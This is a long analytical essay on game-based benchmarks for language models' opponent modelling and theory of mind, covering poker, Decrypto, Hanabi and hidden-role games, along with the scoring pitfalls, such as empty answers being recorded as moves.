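A model that adapts to a fixed opponent may only be counting the opponent's moves. Suppose an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors plays Rock for 50 rounds and then Scissors for 50. A player who responds to the opponent's most common move so far will keep playing Paper after the switch and lose every remaining round, while one who responds to recent moves will recover almost at once.

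However, the switch doesn't show that the second player understands the opponent, because a player who always picks whatever would have won the previous round loses only one round at the switch. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) suggest adding statistical methods to their Rock, Paper, Scissors test to detect such switches.

An opponent who reacts to the player's moves is harder to handle. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The model fell short of the best response by 0.074 points per round against an opponent that always made the same move, but by 0.906 against one that used a version of tit for tat. The simple program that keeps a table of past moves did about as well as the model against the first opponent, but fell short by only 0.224 against the second.

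Researchers can also keep the opponent's overall behaviour the same but stop it from revealing anything about their cards. When you hold the queen, the Kuhn opponent who bets every king and one jack in three bets two-thirds of the time, and calling is worth nothing on average. If another opponent also bets two-thirds of the time but ignores their card, the chance that a bet comes from a jack rises from one quarter to one half, and calling is worth 1 chip. Both bet equally often, so a player can tell them apart only by tracking which cards they bet with.

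Removing information from a prompt can also show what a model's moves depend on. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its opponent's next move in Rock, Paper, Scissors would be and reminded it to maximise its score. It fell short of the best response by 0.153 points per round. When they removed the record of earlier rounds, the shortfall rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play, even though the prompt still gave the opponent's next move. The model had evidently been relying on the record more than on the prediction. Removing the payoffs instead did not worsen its play, probably because the model had already learned the rules of such a well-known game.

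A change in play doesn't prove that a model understood the information it was given about its opponent. Xie and colleagues gave one of their trained models either the opponent's true beliefs or a shuffled version. Some of its moves changed, but its forecasts were not clearly better with the true beliefs. Without the shuffled version, the changed moves might have looked like evidence that the model was using those beliefs.

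### Scoring stated beliefs

Asking a model for its beliefs gives more direct evidence, provided the scoring rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between a stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability of *q* and a player states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

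The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so the player does best by stating *p* = *q*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. In the Kuhn case where a quarter of bets come from jacks, stating 25% gives an expected penalty of 0.1875, while stating 0% or 50% gives 0.25. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the player would do best by stating 0%, even though a jack is quite possible.

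Xie and colleagues could score forecasts even more precisely because they programmed the opponents. They knew the exact probability of each move and, for some opponents, what the opponent believed the model would do next. They used recorded games of ten rounds, so a model's answers couldn't affect later rounds.

GPT-5.4 reported its opponents' beliefs less accurately than if it had always answered 50% (a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013). Always answering 50% is hard to beat here because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 percentage points from 50%. Asking GPT-5.4 to report these beliefs made no clear difference to how well it predicted the opponents' moves.

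GPT-5.4 did much better when it didn't have to infer how the opponent was thinking. Given the opponent's exact rules for updating beliefs, it calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. In a separate test, it chose the best move 36 times out of 54, and 52 times when it was given the opponent's true beliefs. Each test used only six matches, but the differences are large.

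A predictor trained for the task did better than GPT-5.4 with the same observations from ten rounds, so those rounds contained useful information that GPT-5.4 did not use. However, the predictor had the advantage of having been trained on these opponents.

### Observing without playing

In Wang and Liu's test, a model watches two players in Rock, Paper, Scissors instead of choosing moves itself, and tries to identify each player's strategy from a list of 19. The list includes always playing paper, favouring rock, and playing whatever would beat the other player's last move. Each match has 200 rounds, and the model can see up to 50 of the most recent ones.

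The main score compares the true chances of a win, draw or loss with the chances implied by the model's guesses about the two players. It averages the Brier score with two other measures, including the error in the expected payoff. But the score can't always show whether the model understood both players. If one player chooses all three moves equally often, each result has a one-in-three chance whatever the other player does, so a model that identifies the random player could guess wrongly about the other and still make a perfect forecast.

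Wang and Liu therefore also counted the rounds in which a model named both strategies correctly:

| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours rock v. always plays paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two players with different mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random player v. one who counters the last move | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

In the last match, no model was right in more than two of the 200 rounds. The models' written explanations suggest they failed because they mostly counted how often each player chose each move. A player who counters someone else's last move can look quite ordinary by that measure. To spot the rule, you have to compare each move with the other player's previous one.

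Naming a strategy is a demanding standard, since 50 rounds may not be enough to distinguish two similar mixed strategies. These models are also old. The design is useful because a wrong answer can't come from a poor choice of move. But an observer has no stake in the game and can't test a guess by making a move and seeing the opponent's response.

### Do beliefs lead to moves?

A model's stated belief about its opponent may be accurate but have no influence on its play. Asking for the belief can also change the play that researchers want to explain. Xie and colleagues had models state an estimate of the opponent's strategy and a prediction before each move in live games. This raised GPT-5.4's average score as hider by 9 points per match against the opponent that models learning. The older Qwen2.5-32B scored about 30 points lower when asked for these statements against the opponent that repeats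 winning moves, although the set-up also differed in other ways.

Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by reading beliefs from a model's internal activity. They trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to recover hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from that activity just before the model chose its move. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best action for the beliefs the probes recovered would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

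This suggests that models often fail to use information they have. But the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe may pick up information that the model never uses as a belief about its opponent. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a particular belief, its moves changed only slightly.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tracks a model's beliefs about its opponent and its intended moves through its written reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each of five opponents. It was shown the last ten rounds and told that there was a 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and measured how likely the model was to name each type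 of opponent and to choose each move.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Chance of best move, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. The model rarely identified grim trigger or the random player, but it usually made the best move against both. Defecting is the best response to a random player, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure, so it could play well without identifying that opponent. The score against grim trigger also overstates how well the model played. Once the model defects, defecting is the best move in every later round, so its later defections count as best moves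 even though its own first defection ended cooperation.

Playing against tit for tat exposed the model's tendency to defect. After several rounds of mutual defection, an opponent who copies your last move looks exactly like one who always defects. You can tell them apart by cooperating once and watching the opponent's next move. With the payoffs used here and a 70% chance of another round, doing this loses 1 point if the opponent always defects and gains about 3.7 points on average if it plays tit for tat, so it is worth trying if you think the probability of tit for tat is above about 21%. In the last ten rounds, the model still gave tit for tat an average probability of 43%, but its chance of defecting had risen to 73%. That average combines games in which the model recognised tit for tat with games in which it didn't, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that its moves contradicted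 its beliefs.

The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. Against an opponent who always defected, the belief stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning in a typical round, while the move settled only at the end. This order is consistent with the belief shaping the move, but it would also appear if the model had learned to write its analysis first and its decision last.

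Deleting sentences from the model's reasoning gives better evidence. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, removing the model's remark about this pattern changed what it was likely to write later about the opponent. The remark therefore influenced its later reasoning, though not necessarily its final move.

A wrong belief can also lead to good play. In *SAGE* (2026), a game-playing system that estimates its opponent's type chose the wrong type but still won a large payoff, because the two types played alike. Scoring only the payoff would have hidden the mistake, though it hardly mattered against that opponent.

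### What reasoning traces add

Shadarevian and colleagues looked for signs of opponent modelling in models' written reasoning across the GENSTRAT games. Another language model scored 9,778 explanations of moves on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much they considered the opponent. An explanation scored 0 if it ignored the opponent, 2 if it predicted what the opponent was likely to do, and 3 if it also considered what the opponent expected in return. The scoring model separately rated reasoning about private information and planning ahead.

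Reasoning about private information was associated with better results in games where a player's own cards mattered most. Each extra point on the scale for this reasoning was associated with 1.15 more chips in those games than in others. Each extra point for planning ahead was associated with 0.93 more chips in games where later events mattered most than in others. Reasoning about the opponent had no clear benefit. The difference between the games that depended most and least on the opponent was 0.08 chips, with a standard error of 0.21. Ratings from four judges from three companies showed the same overall pattern on a smaller set of explanations.

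The researchers conclude that reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off" in single deals. This result reflects the games as much as the models, because the models had almost no evidence about their opponents and the researchers' own simulations had shown almost nothing to gain by adapting. Even a model that understood other players very well would have had little chance to benefit.

Explanations are also an imperfect record of how a model chose its move, and players may write more about an opponent when the decision is difficult. The positive results also depended on how the researchers measured the games. With an earlier set of measures, neither private-information reasoning nor planning showed a statistically significant benefit.

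One game does show how assumptions about an opponent can matter in a single deal. In the three-card game where GPT-6 Astra lost chips by bluffing, DeepSeek V3.1 assumed that a bet was equally likely to come from a jack or a king, so it always called with the queen. Calling would have been right against someone who bluffed with every jack, but it was wrong here because the other models almost never bluffed.

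*Poker Arena* (2026) scores how well a model describes its opponent in its reasoning and separately checks whether the model then changes its strategy. Using both measures is more informative than counting mentions of the opponent, because a detailed description is of little use if the model keeps playing the same way.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Some researchers would object to rewarding adaptation at all, because if AI systems ought to play equilibrium strategies, a model that ignores its opponent's habits has done nothing wrong. Riemer and colleagues accept this for settings where every player is a well-designed AI system. But language models mostly deal with people and other imperfect systems, and against them a strategy built for the worst case can win much less than one that adapts. Adapting is also risky. A player who starts calling every bet because the opponent has been bluffing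 will lose chips if the opponent stops bluffing.

Another objection is that a model could pass all these tests without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues reply that a test of an ability should measure whether a system can solve the problem, not how. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, some programs learn an explicit model of their surroundings and others learn only which actions work, but both can end up behaving the same way.

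Their results with the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model support this reply. In Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always made the same move, the model played almost perfectly, but when asked to predict that move, it was right only 64% of the time. It would have lost 0.544 points per round if it had acted on its stated predictions, but it actually lost 0.074. The model would have failed a test that required accurate predictions, even though it had adapted very well.

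But the simple program with a table of past moves did about as well in that game, and few people would say it has a theory of mind. The mechanism also matters in practice because it affects how a system will do against a new opponent. A table of past moves is enough against an opponent who always plays Rock, but it helps much less against a poker player who notices that you have started calling and stops bluffing.

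A behavioural test can rule out some mechanisms, but it can't identify the one a model uses. Two Kuhn poker opponents might bet equally often, one regardless of their card and the other mostly with kings. If the model calls the first opponent more often, it can't be relying only on how often each opponent bets. If it then folds more once the first opponent starts betting only with kings, it can't be relying on an average over all past hands either. It might still be following another rule, and testing for that would require an opponent against whom the rule gives the wrong move.

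## What can word games and hidden-role games test?

In a word game, almost any word can be a signal, whereas a Kuhn poker player can signal only by betting or passing. The same word can also mean different things to different listeners. "Fusion" may make a physicist think of stars and a musician think of jazz, so a player who wants to be understood has to consider what the listener knows.

Many word games also have partners, and no clue works with every partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's expected loss against any opponent.

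The drawback is that nobody can calculate the best move. Even a list of 5,696 nouns allows about 185 billion ways to choose three hints in order. A bigger obstacle is that a hint's value depends on how the listener associates words, which the rules don't state. Where researchers can find the equilibria, there may be too many to single out one best move. For example, if two players win by choosing the same word from a list of four, agreeing on any of the four is an equilibrium.

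Researchers therefore judge play by other standards.

| Standard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts that the game program stores | Whether a guess matches a secret code or role | A sensible guess can be wrong, and a lucky one right |
| A partner's success | Whether the partner understands a hint | The result also depends on the partner |
| Human play | How people do in the same game | People make mistakes, and samples are often small |

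In a hidden-role game, researchers know who the werewolf is, but they usually don't know how strongly a player should have suspected that person. Kuhn poker is simple enough that they can calculate the probability a player should assign to a card, such as one quarter for a jack.

### How Decrypto works

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted a board game for three players. Alice and Bob are partners, and Eve tries to intercept their messages. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same all game. Suppose they are *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn works as follows:

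1. Alice receives a random code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives one public hint for each digit, in order. For 2-3-4, she might give "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Hints must refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound.
3. Bob and Eve separately guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can see which hints went with which digits in earlier turns.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses.

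Eve wins if she guesses two codes correctly or Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

On the first turn, Eve can only guess, with a 1 in 24 chance of being right. But if "lightning" and "Zeus" were both hints for digit 3, she can match "storm" to that digit without knowing the keyword. Alice needs hints that Bob can connect to a keyword but Eve can't connect to the earlier hints.

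The game requires no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or tracking of moving objects, so a bad result is less likely to come from weakness in those skills. Luck matters little for Eve. If she guessed at random among the unused codes, she would intercept two codes in only about 6% of eight-turn games.

### Why Bob has to think about Eve

Lupu and colleagues analyse the game with the Rational Speech Act framework, a standard model of how listeners interpret speakers. Bob gives each possible code *m* a weight:

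weight(*m*) = *L*(*m*)^(λβ) × (1 − *E*(*m*))^(λε)

*L*(*m*) is the probability of the code based only on what the hints mean, and *E*(*m*) is the probability that Eve would guess it. The parameter λ measures how reliably Alice picks good hints. β and ε measure how much a misunderstanding and an interception would matter on this turn. Dividing each weight by the total gives Bob's probabilities.

Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". The last two clearly mean *thunder* and *plane*, but "fusion" could mean *star* or *jazz*. Going by meaning alone, the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 are equally likely. But say Alice used "sun" for *star* on an earlier turn. Eve would probably connect "fusion" with "sun", so suppose she would guess 1-3-4 with probability 60% and 2-3-4 with probability 10%. With λ, β and ε all equal to 1, the weights are:

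- 1-3-4: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- 2-3-4: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Bob should therefore put the probability that "fusion" means *jazz* at 0.45/0.65 = 69%. If Alice had meant *star*, she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve could connect with "sun". Bob can work this out only by considering what Alice expects Eve to think.

The formula shows why beliefs matter, but it can't be used to determine the correct answers, because nobody knows the true values of *L* and *E* for a given listener. It also treats each turn separately. Eve guesses at random on the first turn, so the formula doesn't penalize Alice for an obvious hint, even though that hint will help Eve for the rest of the game.

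### What a word list can do

The benchmark has 680 keywords, which make over 8.8 billion possible sets of four. A model can't have memorised every game, but if it had learned a few good hints for each keyword, it could use them in any game. A new set of keywords therefore changes the task less than new rules would. Researchers can also supply their own keywords.

Lupu and colleagues compared the models with simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The Alice program finds the *K* nouns most similar to a keyword, removes any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random as the hint. The Bob program matches each hint to the most similar keyword. The Eve program averages the embeddings of the earlier hints for each digit and finds the best match between those averages and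 the new hints.

If Alice and Bob use the same embeddings, Bob never misunderstands a hint. A larger *K* produces more obscure hints, which confuse Eve but not Bob. If Alice and Bob use different embeddings, Bob can misunderstand hints too. For example, "oil" is the 50th most similar noun to "fire" in GloVe embeddings but isn't among the 1,000 most similar in Word2Vec. When *K* was above 128, most games between partners with different embeddings ended in misunderstandings.

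When *K* was 16, teams of matching programs outperformed every language model team in the main comparison. The language models were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all released between May 2024 and January 2025.

The matching programs share embeddings that work more like a secret codebook than like the "perfect" theory of mind Lupu and colleagues attribute to them. The program playing Alice does well without considering what Eve has learned, so a high score for a team of identical players is weak evidence that they model other players. Language models could in principle benefit in the same way from playing with copies of themselves, but Lupu and colleagues found no such advantage.

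### Playing with people

Partners who don't share a codebook provide a better test. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with a model or program in Bob's place, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses.

| Player in Bob's role | Release | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 40% | 6.9 |
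| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | February 2025 | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 3% | 4.7 |
| GloVe program | – | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec program | – | 0% | 2.7 |

The programs that never misunderstood their own copies lost every game with a human partner.

The human results come from only ten games, and each model replayed those same games three times, so the published margins of error don't show how much the results would change with other human players. Replays also put models at a disadvantage because Alice's hints are fixed, whereas in the original games she could change her style after Bob misread a hint.

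Models did better as Eve. Across the ten games, DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14, compared with about 8 for Llama 3.1 70B. Lupu and colleagues also tested a small Llama model that other researchers had trained on false-belief stories from the ExploreToM generator. It did slightly worse than the ordinary version in both roles, so there is no sign that the training helped.

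Prompt wording doesn't seem to explain the models' poor play. Across 625 prompt combinations, the size of the Llama model affected game length more than the wording did.

### Testing beliefs during the game

Decrypto also lets researchers pause a game and ask players what they or others believe. Two of its tests adapt an experiment in which a child opens a Smarties box and finds pencils instead of sweets. The experimenter asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and what another child would think is in it. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

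In the Decrypto version, Eve answers three separate prompts. One asks her to guess the keywords. Another reveals them and asks what she thought they were before the reveal. This tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed. The third also reveals them but asks what a second interceptor who hadn't seen them would guess, which tests false belief. Lupu and colleagues counted only turns on which Eve's original guess was wrong.

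Eve passes the weak version of the test if she names anything other than the real keywords, and the strong version if she repeats her original guess exactly. Most models did well on the weak version, but none scored above 10% on the strong one. Llama 3.1 70B slightly outperformed the newer reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The weak version is too easy, because four random words would pass. The strong version is too strict, because Eve has to come up with the same four words again in the later prompts without seeing her original guess. On the false-belief question, a different answer may even be better, since a second interceptor could easily guess different words. A fairer test might check whether the predicted words fit the hints that an interceptor had seen.

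A third test measures perspective taking, the ability to reason from another person's viewpoint. It is based on Jean Piaget's experiment in which children describe how a model of three mountains looks from another position. After Alice gives her hints, she must predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn. They did this even on the first turn, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve didn't know the keywords.

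Lupu and colleagues see two failures here. The models appear to assume that Eve knows what they know, and if they really expect her to intercept the code, they should choose different hints. But the models can give only one prediction. If Eve has a 52% chance of naming the correct code, no other code can be more likely, so always predicting the correct one is the best strategy and would be right about 52% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B avoided the pattern but predicted Eve's guesses less accurately than the other models.

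The models' explanations are better evidence of a failure. Only Llama 3.1 70B's explanation included the fact that Eve could do no better than guess at random on the first turn. To measure this failure more reliably, researchers could ask Alice for the probability that Eve will intercept the code and grade her estimates with the Brier score.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* has a slightly more cautious abstract in its version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The abstract says that models trail people and the simple programs on "key game metrics", but repeats that state-of-the-art reasoning models do worse on the belief tests than older models. In the 2025 results, those reasoning models were o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the finding is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The abstract also compares the models'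 errors to those of children under five. This comparison fits the perspective-taking test better than the Smarties tests, because most models passed the weak version of the Smarties test, which young children tend to fail.

### Choosing the same word

Decrypto's open-ended hints make it hard to say what Alice should have done. Rocca and colleagues' matching game from July 2026, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, gives players only four words. A Schelling point is a choice that people tend to settle on without communicating because it stands out. In a scenario with a tailor and a surgeon, the expected word depends on who knows the other's profession, but a player can also reach each expected word by following a simple rule.

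| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | A simple rule that also works |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | Choose the word that fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | For the surgeon, choose your own profession's word |
| Neither | Bicycle | Choose the odd one out |

Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that players can pass the first condition without theory of mind, because they only need to know which word relates to both professions. In the second condition, the surgeon can succeed while ignoring the tailor, so only the tailor's choice tests theory of mind. Players may also pass the third without thinking about each other, by noticing that "bicycle" is unrelated to the other words. But no single rule in the table works in all three conditions, so the best evidence of theory of mind is a model changing its choice when the players' knowledge changes.

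Ten of the 14 models came from Google, and most were small open models. When both players knew the other's profession, most models agreed on the expected word in fewer than half of their games. When only one player knew, most models scored 20–30%, which is about what you would expect if the surgeon always chose "scalpel" and the tailor chose at random. That fits the researchers' finding that the player who knew both professions caused most of the failures. When neither player knew, most models scored 10–30% if they were prompted to consider what the other player knew, and almost always failed otherwise.

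These percentages are rough. Each model played ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, so one game changes a score by 10 percentage points. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon.

The models' written reasoning shows two kinds of failure. When neither player knew the other's profession, models often chose the word for their own profession, as if their partner would think of it too. In other failed games, the model correctly described what each player knew but still chose badly.

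However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which earned the best score, also wrote the scenarios and labelled these errors, so its own word associations helped determine the expected answers.

### Hints in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and can give a limited number of hints about the colour or number of one another's cards. Suppose the red stack needs a 2, and a partner tells you that one of your cards is red. Your partner hasn't told you the number, but you might infer that the card is the 2 and that your partner wants you to play it.

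*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in five-player Hanabi. The best, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 of the 25 cards. Llama 3.1 8B averaged less than one card.

The researchers also measured how well the players understood one another. Whenever a player gave a hint, it explained its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its own interpretation, and another language model compared these statements.

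Models that understood hints better as recipients tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. Game score had a correlation of 0.58 with how well models predicted their partner's interpretation when giving hints. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's intentions matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation. But the difference could easily be chance, because with only 14 models the approximate 95% intervals are 0.38 to 0.92 and 0.07 to 0.85.

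The correlations also don't show that understanding hints causes better play, because a generally stronger model may do better at both. Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same average understanding score as DeepSeek-R1 (75.8 compared with 77.7) but played fewer than two cards per game.

Specialised programs play Hanabi far better than language models do. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) report in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that separately trained programs now achieve near-perfect results when they play together. Hanabi is therefore of little use for comparing the best specialised programs, but it was still very difficult for the language models of 2025.

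### Blood on the Clocktower

In hidden-role games, players also have to deal with lies. Several tests use such games, including *The MindGames Challenge*. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, which is similar to Werewolves but more elaborate. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Most players also have a special power, and some of the information they receive may be false.

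Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played as the good team against copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 Elo points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it should win about 92% of games between them.

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One of the Demon's helpers had a power that didn't require staying alive, so he suggested that the Demon accuse him. The village executed the helper, and a good player then used a power to confirm that the helper was evil. The good team concluded that the Demon really was the Investigator, and the evil team won.

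The plan worked because the evil team correctly predicted what a good player would discover and what the others would infer from it. But accusing a teammate to gain trust is a familiar tactic in hidden-role games, so the model may have recalled and adapted it.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but a helper could take the Demon's place. The good team would lose immediately if the village executed the Saint, a good player. The helper supported executing the Demon and argued that if the game continued afterwards, the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next, and even the Saint agreed.

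This plan depended on the details of that game, so recall is a less likely explanation. It also relied on the good players believing that the game would end if they had found the Demon. But Patel picked both games as highlights, so they don't show how often models manage plays like these.

### Persuasion, rules and luck

A team can win a hidden-role game without tracking beliefs well. Its players may be persuasive, know the rules better, receive useful roles or face gullible opponents. Patel attributes the newer models' gains to better long-term coherence and coordination as well as strategic reasoning. In a game with so many special powers, a model can also lose because it forgets what a role does, even if it judges the other players correctly.

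Separate results for each side show that a single rating can hide different strengths. Clocktower Radio, another Blood on the Clocktower leaderboard, gave Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro almost the same rating in spring 2026:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

Patel's tournament may show a similar split. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly equal as evil players. OpenAI's advantage came from playing as good players, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. This suggests they were better at judging what to believe, but good players also have to persuade the village to vote with them. Persuasion may be easier when every other good player is a copy of the same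 model. In the earlier training study on social games, copies often repeated one another's accusations.

*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, Foaster's report on an older Werewolf tournament between seven models, also gives each model separate ratings as a wolf and as a villager. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5 successfully manipulated the village 93% of the time on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 60% to 44% as more information came out, but it was an excellent villager and finished second overall.

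Luck makes small differences between models hard to trust. Clocktower Radio has pairs of models play mirrored games so that neither benefits from playing an easier side, but after about 30 matches the margin of error is still roughly 100 points either way. If the margins in Patel's tournament were similar, its 430-point gap is too large to dismiss as luck, but a 50-point gap could easily be luck.

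Mirakhor (2026) argues in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers should measure reasoning about hidden mental states directly instead of relying on outcomes. A thesis on Secret Hitler, *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, takes a similar approach by scoring how accurately models identify other players' roles and how well they keep up a deception. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a memory of the game improved results, and win rates in the fascist (hidden villain) roles fell by up to 23.2%.

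Scores for identifying roles need a baseline. In a village of seven with two werewolves, a villager who accuses another player at random will be right one time in three. Even a score above that baseline doesn't show that a player's suspicions were reasonable, because someone may suspect the right person for a bad reason.

Researchers could use recorded games to test belief tracking apart from persuasion and much of the luck. They could stop a game before a vote, show several models the same public conversation, and ask them how likely each player is to be the Demon. Blanco reports that 538 games from Patel's project are available online with the players' full reasoning, which researchers would have to hide from the models. The test would still miss part of how players form beliefs, because the models couldn't question suspects or set traps for liars.

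## What errors can make a game score misleading?

A well-designed game can still produce a misleading score. In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play 1,855 games. Their first report described Kimi K2 as a skilled strategist that chose the right moment to betray its partners. When they checked the raw answers, they found that Kimi K2 had given no answer most of the time.

### Empty answers recorded as moves

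The study limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Models trained to reason spend tokens on thinking before they answer, and Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often used up the whole limit this way and returned an empty answer. The program running the games then filled in a standard move without reporting an error.

In Strategic Claim, the bluffing game with secret numbers, the standard move was to claim a 1 and challenge any claim of 5 or more. The program made this move for Kimi K2 on 1,274 of 1,280 turns and for GPT-5-mini on 1,101 of 1,280. Each game had its own standard move, so the same fault made Kimi K2 appear to play differently in each one.

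| Game | Move recorded for an empty answer | Share of Kimi K2's turns without a usable answer | How Kimi K2 appeared to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1 | 99.5% | Almost never bluffed |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 78% | Betrayed its partners |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 89% | Bid perfectly |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a missing answer counted as defection. The other models nearly always cooperated, so Kimi K2 usually earned the maximum 5 points when it failed to answer, and it won every game against them. Its recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the 15 rounds, which looked like a plan to build trust and then exploit it. In the auction, a missing answer counted as a bid of half the item's value. That is also the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer looked like an ideal bidder.

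In a related problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers broke off before the end, and the program searched the unfinished text for anything resembling a move. In the word-matching game, this kind of search made "word" the second most common match between two players, occurring in 62 games.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move only if it matches the model's raw answer. They drop a model's rating for a game if fewer than half of its moves pass this check, which leaves Kimi K2 with no ratings. This is much better than counting invented moves, but the remaining moves may not be typical. They may come mostly from easy decisions, because a model is more likely to finish within the limit when a decision needs little thought.

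A later version, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty answers in 20 games of Strategic Claim under the same limit. Comparing the two versions' recorded moves would suggest a large change in strategy, but the main difference was that the newer model answered.

### How one model's errors changed other ratings

The invented moves also affected the ratings of models that had answered properly. Counting a draw as half a win, these models scored 82% to 100% in Strategic Claim against the two models that mostly hadn't answered, but 35% to 66% against one another. The table shows their ratings before and after the correction.

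| Model | All recorded games | Valid games only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1720 | 1562 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1693 | 1517 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1656 | 1507 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1574 | 1426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1530 | 1488 |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that easy wins had inflated these ratings by 43 to 176 points. But most of the drop occurs because the corrected ratings average 1500, so removing two low-rated models lowers the other five by about 135 points on average, whichever models they beat. The gaps between models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 went from 44 points behind Gemini 2.0 to 62 points ahead after the correction, while the top three kept their order. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all six remaining models rose by 116 to 144 points, so the gaps between them hardly changed.

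Even modest changes in the gaps between models' ratings can distort a comparison across games. The first report's most striking result was a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Strategic Claim and in Text-Dixit, the game about predicting a partner's confidence. It suggested that models good at outwitting an opponent were bad at understanding a partner. Part of this correlation came from the rating method, which depended on the order of the games and included games that models played against themselves. A better method weakened the correlation to −0.81.

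After the researchers removed the invalid games, only four models still had ratings in both games. The correlation between their ratings in the two games was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so two rankings would match perfectly or be exact opposites by chance about 8% of the time (2 in 24). No result from four models could therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

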